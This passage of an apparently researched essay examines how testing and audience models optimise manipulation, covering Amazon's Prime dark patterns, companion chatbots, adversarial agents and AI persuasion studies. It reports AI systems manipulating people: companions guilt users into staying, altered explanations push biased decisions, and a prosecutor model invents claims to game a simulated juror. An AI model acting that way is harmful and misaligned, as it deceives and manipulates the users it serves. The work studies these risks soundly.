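But the extra clicks fell rapidly from day to day. Clicks on the neighbouring button also rose, by 27%. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people clicked expecting to reach their webmail, and that some then tried the neighbouring button to see whether it was broken too. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to spare users the annoyance.

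Feedback probably explains the difference in speed. Someone who clicks the wrong button finds out within a second and knows which click caused it, whereas someone who hears one more advertisement an hour gets no such signal. Manipulative designs probably differ in the same way. Users notice immediately when a fake "close" button opens a shop, but a customer who paid too much because of a false discount may never find out.

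A short test can make a harmful change look successful. In another Microsoft experiment, a bug showed people a blank page, and recorded page views rose sharply because people kept reloading it. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that worsens its results. People have to search more often, which looks like success at first, but later they leave.

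### Reasons for a company to hold back

As users slowly learn to ignore advertisements, a company that depends on their coming back loses revenue, but if it measures this loss, it can act before most of the learning has happened. In 2011, Google changed its formula for choosing advertisements so that it accounted for their long-term effect on users and gave more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. Over two years, Google also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

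Google introduced one of the mobile advertising reductions over ten weeks, to a tenth of its traffic each week. According to a passage of the 2015 paper quoted in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017), the click rate in each group jumped immediately because the remaining advertisements were better, then kept rising as people learned to trust them. It had risen further in the groups that started earlier.

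How the cut could pay for itself is less clear. Google's researchers break revenue down into a chain of factors:

revenue = users × tasks per user × searches per task × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

If the number of ads per search falls by half, the product of the other factors must double to keep revenue the same. Gwern points out that the published chart shows the click rate rising by at most 20%. He infers that people must have searched considerably more, and he criticises Google for not saying by how much. But his calculation assumes that the price per click stayed the same, and advertisers competing for half as many places may well have bid more.

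Gwern, who writes essays on his own website, faced the same decision on a tiny scale. In 2017 he switched his banner advertisements on and off in random two-day blocks for more than nine months. He compared days rather than visitors so that he could detect the loss of people who never arrived, for instance because an annoyed reader hadn't shared a link. He estimated that the advertisements had reduced his traffic by 9.7%. This was more than the loss of about 3% he had decided beforehand to tolerate, so he removed them.

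These cases are encouraging. Companies have a strong incentive to hold back when users return every day and can easily ignore the next advertisement, but that incentive is weak when a company needs to fool each customer only once. Annoying even returning users can be profitable. Pandora's extra advertisements, for example, led more people to pay $4.99 a month to remove them.

Users may also tolerate a lot of advertising. Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of advertisements since 2013. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), several of them employed by Facebook's owner, Meta, offered 53,166 people money to give up Facebook for a month. The typical amount they required was $31.95 among those without advertisements and $31.04 among those with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. People with advertisements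 did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook. Some advertisements may be useful enough to make up for the others, or people may hardly mind them. Either way, users who learn what Facebook's advertisements are like seem unlikely to leave because of them.

A company also has to want to know what its users learn. In his slides for the same study, Collis says that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day. Seeing what users learn from a single change takes three months or more, so no company could follow up more than a small fraction of these tests. Looking through old records instead of experimenting would not help much either. When Goli and colleagues tried that with Pandora's data, the records suggested that more advertising would lead to fewer subscriptions, but the experiment showed that it led to more.

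### People tune out warnings too

Habituation weakens people's response to anything that keeps appearing without consequence, including messages meant to protect them, so it guards against lures only by accident. Anderson, Vance and colleagues found in the laboratory that people responded less to a computer security warning the more often they saw it, and that varying its appearance slowed the decline.

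Someone whose browser has warned her about a dozen harmless websites will probably click past the next warning, even though that site may steal her password. People could likewise learn to ignore a label that warns of AI persuasion if it appeared on every message.

Varying the look of warnings is therefore a sensible defence, but the same method works for lures, and sellers who keep testing new versions vary theirs without trying to. A warning usually stays the same unless somebody decides to redesign it. Changing it often also makes it easier to fake, because people recognise a genuine warning partly by its familiar look.

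## Dark patterns: from Amazon's cancellation screens to chatbot farewells

People who search the web see new advertisements every day and can learn a little from each. A subscription gives them fewer chances to learn, because a customer who presses the wrong button once is then charged repeatedly. A "dark pattern" is an interface design that steers people into a choice they would not otherwise make. The comparison is usually with a plain screen that shows both options equally clearly, which an experimenter can build as a control.

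The best-documented dark patterns are the ones the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, attributes to Amazon. They concern Prime, a membership that includes fast delivery and video streaming and renews automatically. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and Amazon collected $25 billion a year in fees from it.

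### Two clicks to join, six to leave

Amazon shoppers without Prime had to respond to an offer at checkout before they could pay. A large orange button advertised free two-day shipping, and shoppers could decline it through a small blue link. Clicking the button started a free trial of Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase. The price and the automatic renewal were disclosed in small print at the bottom of the page.

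From 2016, Amazon Prime members who wanted to cancel online had to go through a sequence of screens that Amazon called Iliad, the title of Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, compared with one or two clicks to join. The button marked "End Membership" only opened the sequence. The next pages reminded members of their benefits, offered them other payment plans and repeatedly asked whether they would rather decide later. Only the last button on the last page ended the membership at once. On a phone, the process took at least eight clicks.

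The FTC sorts these designs into six kinds:

| Dark pattern | How it works | Example at Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Forced action | People must do something extra before they can go on | Shoppers had to answer the Prime offer before paying |
| Interface interference | Some information is far more prominent than the rest | Pages repeated "free shipping" in colour but gave the renewal terms once, in small print |
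| Obstruction | Needless steps discourage an action | Members had to turn down several offers before they could cancel |
| Misdirection | One thing draws attention away from another | A bright button accepted the offer and a plain link declined it |
| Sneaking | Relevant information comes late or stays hidden | The order total left out the price of Prime |
| Confirmshaming | The wording makes refusal embarrassing | "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping" |

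Amazon disputed the prosecution's account. It argued that benefits rather than design tricks drew people to Prime, and that its pages were at least as clear as those of other subscription services. Its trial brief, quoted in OPB's *Did Amazon trick people into paying for Prime?* (2025), called occasional mistakes "inevitable" for such a popular programme.

Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) found for the FTC on one point, holding that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before showing them the terms. It left the larger questions to a jury: whether the terms were clear, whether customers had consented and whether cancelling was simple. Amazon had its own evidence on these questions, including research in which people could find, understand and complete the Iliad screens. The two sides settled during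 the trial, before the jury reached a verdict.

### What Amazon's tests counted

Amazon regularly tested new versions of its checkout pages. In 2018, a team tried clearer versions on a small share of American shoppers. It changed the orange button's label to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", shortened the refusal option to "No Thanks" and moved the price and renewal terms out of the small print. The FTC alleges that the changes reduced sign-ups and that Amazon dropped them for this reason, though the results are redacted in the public complaint.

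In June 2019, a senior executive told the Prime team to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". Amazon introduced a clearer page in the United States in September 2020. By November it could see that Prime would miss its financial goals, and in December executives decided to return to the old design. Amazon had been studying mistaken sign-ups since 2016, but it took only about three months to detect and reverse a loss of sign-ups.

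An internal memorandum from 2020 offers an explanation for this. It called the company's approach "short sighted" because the experiments used the existing page as their baseline and measured only sign-ups and paying members. Suppose that of 1,000 shoppers, 50 want Prime and join, and another 10 join by mistake. A clearer page that prevents every mistake, without putting off anyone who wants Prime, lowers sign-ups from 60 to 50. The test would show this as a 17% loss, and the loss would be larger if the old page misled more people.

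An A/B test can therefore lead a company to keep a dark pattern, no matter who designed it or why. Avoiding this would have required a different measure, and Amazon had the data for one. The FTC gave the court evidence that many members who entered the Iliad screens without cancelling used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented, so it counted these members as successes, whereas a measure that counted only members who used the service would have treated them as failures of the design. Cancellations fell by 14% at one point after the launch, according to Inverse's *Are You Sure?*, which summarises Business Insider's reporting on internal documents.

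Harry Brignull, a designer who has campaigned against dark patterns since 2010, argues in Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* that a business will probably adopt whatever design proves most profitable in a test "with little further discussion". By the FTC's account, Amazon's staff did discuss the problem at length. Designers and researchers pushed for clearer pages every year from 2018 to 2021, and people at one senior meeting openly asked how many sign-ups the company was willing to lose. But the employees who noticed the problem could not fix it. Amazon judged the Prime team largely by its number of subscribers, and a separate design team, judged partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, had no authority over the checkout.

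### Counting the correction time

Amazon introduced a shorter version of Iliad in the United States in March 2023 in response to regulators, though the FTC dates the change to around April. The FTC sued that June, after Amazon had already dropped the longest version.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of Iliad, 2016 | Shorter US version, March 2023 | 6 to 7 years |
| FTC's first formal demand for information, 16 March 2021 | Shorter US version, March 2023 | 2 years |
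| FTC's lawsuit, 21 June 2023 | Settlement, 25 September 2025 | 2 years 3 months |
| First research on mistaken sign-ups, 2016 | Settlement, 25 September 2025 | About 9 years |

The first figure is a range because the FTC gives only the year of the launch. Inverse dates the launch to 2017, which would shorten the figure by about a year. The enrolment pages lasted longer. Amazon changed them several times, but the FTC argued that they had broken the law since 2014, and Amazon was not obliged to fix them until the settlement. If the FTC was right, that correction took about eleven years.

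Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, had highlighted the designs more than four years before the settlement, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed the label on one Iliad button from "Cancel My Benefits" to "Continue to Cancel", so that members would not think they had finished. American members got the new label in October 2022, at least nine months later, although a company can test a button label in a week or two.

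Amazon could have run about 170 two-week tests in Iliad's lifetime, but according to the FTC, it made no substantial change to the American version before 2023. The case is therefore a poor example of a machine that keeps finding new tricks before people notice the old ones. One trick lasted for years because the people who could have stopped it didn't. This supports the last of the four premises set out at the start, that overseers are slow, much better than the first, that systems search fast.

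Customers varied widely in how long they took to notice that they had joined. Amazon studied people who had phoned to say they had joined by accident, and grouped them by how long they had taken to call. The groups included people it had charged once, three times, six times and twelve times. At the earlier price of $12.99 a month, twelve charges come to $155.88, and Amazon refunded at most one month through the Iliad screens. These customers had usually noticed a line on a bank statement rather than a misleading button. Noticing it protected them from further charges, but the next shopper still met the same page.

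The FTC describes the $2.5 billion settlement as a $1 billion penalty plus $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. The refunds average about $43 a person, and the whole settlement equals five weeks of Prime's fees. Amazon must also show a clear button for declining Prime, state the terms prominently and make cancelling easy. Smith (2025) reports in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* that the company maintained that it and its executives had "always followed the law".

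The number of people who joined by mistake is still disputed. According to the law firm Katten, an FTC lawyer told the jury that Amazon had estimated more than 35 million enrolments without consent over seven years. That would be about 14,000 a day. Several Amazon employees had testified that the number was small.

Compensation took longer still. The FTC (2026) announced additional payments on 17 September 2026, about ten years after the launch of Iliad. Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order has raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200 and made the remaining payments automatic.

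### Mild and aggressive versions of the same offer

Court documents can't show how many people would have joined on a neutral page. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, compared sign-ups with and without dark patterns, using a made-up product. They surveyed nearly 2,000 American adults about privacy, then told them they had been signed up for a data protection plan that would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. Participants believed the offer was real, and they could turn it down.

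The control group saw two plain buttons, one to accept and one to decline. The mild version labelled acceptance as "recommended" and replaced the decline button with "Other options". To decline, people who chose that had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added several screens about identity theft, which people could not skip until a timer ran out, and a confusingly worded final question.

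Acceptance was 11.3% in the control group, 25.8% with the mild version and 41.9% with the aggressive one. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without making people measurably angrier than the control did, whereas the aggressive version made them markedly angrier. A higher monthly fee made no clear difference to acceptance, which suggests that many people were not weighing the offer at all. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version.

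A second experiment compared individual tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked particularly well. All three appear in some form in the FTC's description of Prime.

Mild designs can have large effects. Brignull describes a study by Chile's consumer protection agency in which more than 70,000 people saw different versions of a website's request to track them with cookies. Making refusal the default raised the share who refused by 86 percentage points. The pre-selected answer determined the outcome for most people, even though it told them nothing false and probably annoyed very few of them.

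Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants saw the offer once, in a survey they presumably wanted to finish. A real shopper who gets angry can close the page, and one who has seen the same trick five times may avoid it. The experiment measures how strongly a first exposure affects people and how much it irritates them, which is what a company would learn from a short A/B test, but it doesn't measure how long the effect lasts.

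### How many people see the trick

Mild designs may cause no anger partly because people don't notice them. Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, examined 240 popular Android apps and found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them, with an average of about seven per app. They then showed recordings of apps in use to 589 people and asked whether they had noticed any malicious design. Of those who watched an app with dark patterns, 55% said no, 20% were unsure and 25% said yes.

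Only a quarter noticed, even though the question gave them reason to be suspicious. People might do better when their own money is at stake, or worse when they are hurrying to buy something. Familiarity could also be part of the explanation, since someone who encounters seven dark patterns in an ordinary app may come to see them as normal design rather than as tactics. Amazon's defence that its pages resembled those of other companies fits this explanation.

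Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' survey suggests one reason why people who notice a manipulative design may still not resist it. Respondents, especially younger ones, were often unsure what harm such a design could do them. A shopper who sees that a button is designed to hurry her, but thinks the worst outcome is a few extra emails, has little reason to read the small print and may not realise she is signing up for a subscription.

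This complicates the idea that a single threshold separates tricks that work from tricks that people notice. A person can miss a trick, notice it and not care, or notice it and get angry. Only the last response is likely to hurt the company soon.

### Emotional replies to a goodbye

Unlike a web page, which presents the same obstacle to everyone who wants to leave, a chatbot can answer each person individually and appeal to a relationship. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied this in companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Most of these apps make money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they tend to earn more from longer conversations.

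The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. The share rose with the length of the conversation and exceeded half in the longest ones. So the most involved users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives the software a chance to try to keep them.

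The researchers then tested six companion apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the user. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye, and the researchers classified the reply. Across 1,200 farewells, the apps responded with one of six manipulative tactics 37% of the time. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others mentioned something the user would miss, such as a selfie the companion had just taken. Some pleaded that the companion existed only for the user, or described it physically holding the user back.

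In a controlled experiment, 3,300 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot that used these tactics. Manipulative farewells increased activity after a goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people normally do very little at that point. If ten people would ordinarily send one more message between them, 14 times as many is only 1.4 messages each. But the result shows that a single sentence can keep people in a conversation they have just said they want to end.

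The analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger at the pressure, not enjoyment. A reply such as "I told you I have to go" is a protest, but it counts as another message in the app's statistics. The tactics also made people more likely to call the companion manipulative, to say they would leave the app and criticise it to others, and to think the company was exposed to legal action. These reactions were strongest when the wording was needy or coercive. However, people stated their intentions after only one chat, and those who say they will leave an app don't always do it.

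### Does testing favour tricks that people tolerate?

If aggressive tricks cause a backlash and mild ones don't, as in these experiments, a system that keeps testing may settle just below the level at which people get annoyed. It would keep the tricks that people are least likely to complain about, so complaints would become a poor guide to how much manipulation there is.

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, the aggressive version got 419 of every 1,000 people to sign up, and the mild one got 258. An A/B test that counts only sign-ups would choose the aggressive version, even though it angered people. The mild version is better for the company only if the backlash against the aggressive one costs more than the extra 161 sign-ups are worth. For example, if losing a customer altogether costs as much as five sign-ups bring in, the aggressive version is the worse choice when it drives away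 at least 33 more people in every 1,000 than the mild one does.

A company might easily lose that many, but it has to count them. The experiments on search advertisements and internet radio showed that people can take months to change their habits, so a two-week test would record most of the gain from an aggressive design and little of the loss. The problem is worse for companion apps, because angry users send messages too. An app that selected replies by how much people wrote after saying goodbye could end up favouring replies that infuriate them. If the app selected replies by how many users remained after three months, the company would have reason to drop the needy and coercive ones and keep those that play on curiosity. Flattery, which general-purpose chatbots can use to similar effect, would probably pass that test too.

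A relatively far-sighted company would thus be expected to settle on mild manipulation. This is uncomfortable because measuring long-term effects also led Google to show fewer advertisements. Such measurement protects users from tricks that make them leave, but not from tricks they never notice. For example, someone who joined Prime by mistake and doesn't check her bank statement stays longer than someone who feels cheated.

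Some evidence suggests that Amazon paid attention to such a limit, although people rather than software were watching it. The FTC quotes an executive who wrote in early 2021 that he might "land in the same place" on the Prime pages, but was concerned about press coverage and the risk of regulation. He also asked how competitors' pages compared. The limit in his message is what journalists and regulators will tolerate, which depends on what other companies are doing. By 2022, Amazon had also removed the embarrassing refusal from its main offer page, but kept the bright button and the plain link for existing customers. This fits the inference that the irritating feature would go first. But another checkout page still told shoppers that Amazon would "hate" for them to miss out, and staff objections could explain the change just as well.

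Amazon's documents, as the FTC presents them, are good evidence that the company kept dark patterns because of test results. When clearer pages reduced sign-ups, executives withdrew those pages. The documents are much weaker evidence that Amazon discovered the patterns through testing. Iliad began as a project with the stated goal of retaining members who tried to cancel, and a designer could think of adding more pages without running thousands of experiments.

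No comparable internal record is public for the companion apps. Repeated testing could have produced the clinging farewells, but so could a developer's instruction to be affectionate, or a language model's imitation of the many fictional lovers who beg someone to stay. For contrast, De Freitas and colleagues also examined Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation with no premium features to sell, and found no manipulative farewells. This result makes it unlikely that all companion chatbots inherently behave this way. It is consistent with a commercial motive, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in its purpose and characters, and a company can act on a commercial motive without running tests.

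## Searching on a model of the audience instead of on people

A company that tests stimuli on people has to wait for their responses and show them its failures as well as its successes. It can avoid much of this by searching on a model of its audience. The company records how people behave in ordinary conditions, fits a program to predict their behaviour, tests stimuli on that program, and shows real people only the most promising ones. Meta's AdLlama learned to write advertisements from predicted clicks this way. The method also works for games and conversations, where each move has to fit what the person just did.

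### Programs trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs called adversaries to steer people's choices in three simple games. They considered training on live people unfeasible, because people take time to respond and the method needs a very large number of samples. So they built a stand-in for people, called the learner model, and trained the adversaries against it.

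The learner model is a small neural network that keeps a running summary of a player's past choices and rewards and uses it to predict the next choice. The researchers fitted it to records of people who had played without an adversary, then froze it. The adversary, which controls what the player sees or earns, then played against the learner model repeatedly. Reinforcement learning made the moves that produced the desired behaviour more likely. When a real person plays, the learner model only updates its summary from that person's choices and rewards, and the adversary can read the summary before its next move.

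In the two-choice game, participants repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth a cent, or a sad one. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. It decided in advance which squares would pay on each turn, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. The researchers fitted the learner model to published records of 484 people and then tested the adversary on 157 new participants, who chose the target square 70% of the time.

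The adversary placed the target's rewards on turns when the player was likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. In one simulated game, it began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards without the player seeing them. It then rewarded the target only now and then, which kept the player coming back and saved rewards for later. When players tended to try the other square once and then return to the target, the adversary put the other square's reward on the turn just after they had tried it.

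A participant could hardly have detected this, because she saw only the reward from the square she chose. To tell that the squares offered equal rewards overall, she would also have needed to see the rewards from the squares she didn't choose.

The response game tested self-control. Participants pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about the person playing. After training on a model of 770 people, it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 among 139 new participants. It moved the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors, but kept them spread out, since a cluster might have made people more careful again.

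In the trust game, a participant received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. Participants could see this trick as it happened, but by then they had few rounds left to act on it. Another version, trained to equalise the earnings, narrowed the gap between the players, so the method can also serve a fair aim.

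The adversaries had far more practice than the people. For the two-choice game, the researchers tried 18 combinations of settings and checked each one after every 100,000 training iterations, up to 900,000. The trust-game adversaries trained for up to a million iterations. A participant had ten rounds in the trust game and about 100 choices in the two-choice game, which would take a few minutes.

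Each check consisted of 2,000 simulated games, so choosing the best two-choice adversary alone took 18 × 9 × 2,000 = 324,000 games. Participants received at least 40 cents each, so the same games with people would have cost about $130,000, not counting training. A website with a million visitors a day could find that many players in about eight hours. The method therefore helps people without such an audience most, like these researchers, who started from data others had published.

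### Explanations altered to influence decisions

Even a crude model of people, built from few records, can be useful for steering them. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied people who made decisions with the help of an AI recommendation. One task was to guess from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each recommendation came with an explanation that scored how much each fact in the profile had counted toward it.

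For each task, Li and Yin fitted a model of people's decisions to data from 42 to 80 participants, who made 15 decisions each. The models' predictions were correct 65% to 79% of the time. A search then adjusted the scores in the AI's explanations to push people towards chosen answers, for example that men earn more than $50,000 and women less. The altered explanations still had to support the AI's actual recommendation.

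New participants who saw the altered explanations made significantly more unfair decisions in three of the four tasks, on at least one of two measures. Yet they rated these explanations about as transparent, useful and satisfying as other participants rated the genuine ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything wrong. The ratings are indirect evidence of this, because each participant saw only one version, like a user in an A/B test.

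The same technique can help people. When Li and Yin adjusted the explanations to lead people to the answer most likely to be right, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

### Picking one reply out of twelve

A conversation offers far more possible moves than a game with two squares. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on searching among them. It covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The average conversation had seven turns and took nine minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

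The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that predicts how persuasive a reply will be from the conversation so far. In later conversations, the language model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. Over seven turns, a participant therefore read seven replies out of at least 84. The system used a little computing to write and score the rest, which took none of the participant's time.

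How much can such a choice gain? If the predicted and actual effects of the replies follow bell curves, the expected gain in a single turn is:

gain = r × m × σ

Here r is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the actual effects, σ is how much the replies differ in their actual effects, and m depends on the number of replies. For 12 replies, m is about 1.63, and for 20 it is about 1.87. Going from 12 to 20 raises the gain by only 15%, whereas doubling r doubles it. The gain is also small when the replies have similar effects.

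The results fit this last point. With open models that the researchers had trained only for general conversation, the reward model raised the average change of opinion by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. With commercial models, it raised the average by only 0.63 points, from a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the commercial models' replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

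Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion, so copying past successes worked less well than predicting which reply would succeed next. With the reward model, even Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although the reward model that selected its replies was much larger.

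Post-training, which adapts a model after it has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give facts and evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later used the same strategy in a contest with skilled human persuaders.

Personal data, such as a participant's age, party and reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points to an average of 8.5. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a seemingly conflicting result from an earlier experiment with 900 people, in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without such data. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the data, so it can't show how much the data contributed.

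Most of what made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies (open models) | 2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3 points, possibly none | +4.9 points |
| March 2025 GPT-4o in place of August 2024 version | 3.5 points | −12.5 points |
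| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 points | −16 points for March 2025 GPT-4o |

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points. It made about seven inaccurate claims per conversation (30% of 22.5 checkable claims), compared with an average of about one (16% of 5.6).

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose slightly but persuasion did not. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy, and a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. If the falsehoods are only a by-product, a system that filtered them out might lose little of its influence.

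The three studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025, so collecting the conversations, training on them and testing the result took about five months. That is slow compared with a headline test, but once the reward model exists, it can score replies on any issue during the conversation. The influence on participants outlasted the conversation, and a month after they talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change of opinion remained. The rest may have faded because people reconsidered or because they forgot.

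### Asking a language model to play the audience

The reward model required tens of thousands of real conversations. Many companies and researchers now ask an existing language model how people would react, which is much cheaper and requires no such records. In 2026, several studies checked these simulated audiences against real behaviour.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used the Upworthy archive of headline tests. They trained models on tests from before October 2014, then had these models and models without this training pick the winner in 2,892 later pairs in which one headline had clearly beaten the other. Random guessing would be right half the time.

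| Predictor | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without training on clicks | 53.7% |
| Simple word-frequency model trained on past tests | 69.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, without training on clicks | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, an even smaller model, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Training on records of readers' clicks helped much more than using a larger model. Without that training, Qwen3-8B tended to favour headlines with a question mark, which readers clicked less. All the scores would be lower on ordinary tests, where the headlines are often about equally good. When Qwen3-8B had to pick the best headline in a test, from about four on average, it succeeded 46% of the time even after training on clicks.

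In the split by date, what had attracted clicks before October 2014 still predicted them well over the following seven months, so readers hadn't quickly become immune to it. But many of those readers may have been new to the site, and the models don't account for how often the same person has seen a certain style. A search that relied on the models wouldn't detect that readers were growing tired of a style.

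The advantage of training on records also depends on the behaviour being predicted. For watch time on short videos, the trained model was right only about 56% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. For clicks on news stories, a commercial model given the reader's history did about as well as the trained one.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, repeated a survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be, using language models instead of human participants. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently reproduce their size. Jung and An cite a review of more than 100 simulation studies that reached much the same conclusion. Knowing the direction may be enough to discard bad ideas before a live test, but finding the best of a hundred good ideas also requires knowing their effect sizes,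 which a simulated audience predicts least reliably.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

Language models are unusually patient when they simulate customers in conversation. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, examined 2,790 real sales conversations between an AI agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. He gave a language model each conversation up to a certain point and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages without being told how the sale had ended.

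The simulation was close to reality for customers who eventually bought. Customers who did not buy showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of their simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept considering the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers, who were more likely to say they were busy and stop replying. Telling the language model that it could lose interest made it less keen overall, but it then lost interest when playing the wrong customers. A seller trained on these simulated customers would learn that pressure keeps people talking, and might discover the mistake only by driving real customers away.

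Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that repetition alone also shifts simulated people's beliefs. They built a persuader that made no arguments and just repeated at every turn either that the claim under debate was true or that it was false. In a debate on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, this shifted a simulated person's belief by 89 percentage points, while arguments from OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted it by less than one.

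Moore and colleagues then ranked this persuader against five leading language models. It came second with an ordinary simulated audience and first with one given extra information about how beliefs are connected. It came last with their own simulated audience, which tracks several related beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability. An AI judge rated conversations with that audience about as human-like as real ones. This is encouraging, but the audience predicted how particular people's beliefs would change only slightly better than the others did.

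Making the simulated person more rational can cause the opposite error, where the search discards methods that work on people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model persuaded 66% of real people, often with methods that would not have persuaded a perfectly rational simulated target.

These errors can change which method looks best. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI operators that urge residents to flee a wildfire. One had learned from recorded conversations when to switch between styles of persuasion. It came last with simulated residents, at 63%, and first with people playing residents, at 79%. But the samples were small. Counted by conversation, it persuaded 44 of 54 people, only two more than an operator with no special training. The study is an example of how rankings can reverse, and it doesn't establish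 how often that happens.

### What a search does with a model's mistakes

A model of people can be accurate on average and still lead a search to the wrong messages. The winner's curse applies here too, but it comes from the model's errors instead of chance. The messages with the highest scores tend to be the ones the model scores too high. The problem gets worse when the search reaches messages unlike any in the records, because no data has corrected the model's predictions for them. Dezfouli and colleagues call this extrapolation error.

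Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit extrapolation error by keeping the learner models simple. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, lists networks of only three to ten cells for these models. Even so, the two-choice adversary got simulated players to pick the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people. Equal rewards would suggest a baseline of 50%, so the effect was about a quarter smaller on real people. Extrapolation error could explain the difference, but Dezfouli and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that the people in the records differed from those in the test.

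The effect is still strong after losing a quarter of its size, so in a game this simple the limit offers people little protection. A badly wrong model would have weakened the adversary much more. The adversary trained for people achieved only 55% against a standard learning algorithm, because its tactics depended on habits that the algorithm did not share.

A search has more ways to go wrong when it works with language. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The prosecutor had three turns to convince a simulated juror, using a fixed list of evidence, and was rewarded almost entirely for how far it moved the juror towards conviction.

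One model, acting as prosecutor, initially raised a sceptical simulated juror's probability of conviction from 10% to 59%. After 100 training steps, it raised it from 10% to 96%. Over the same training, its invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. It also began to use lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". A human juror would probably find this odd, but the simulated juror had to report its belief as a number after every turn, so the model may have been learning to persuade a language model rather than a person.

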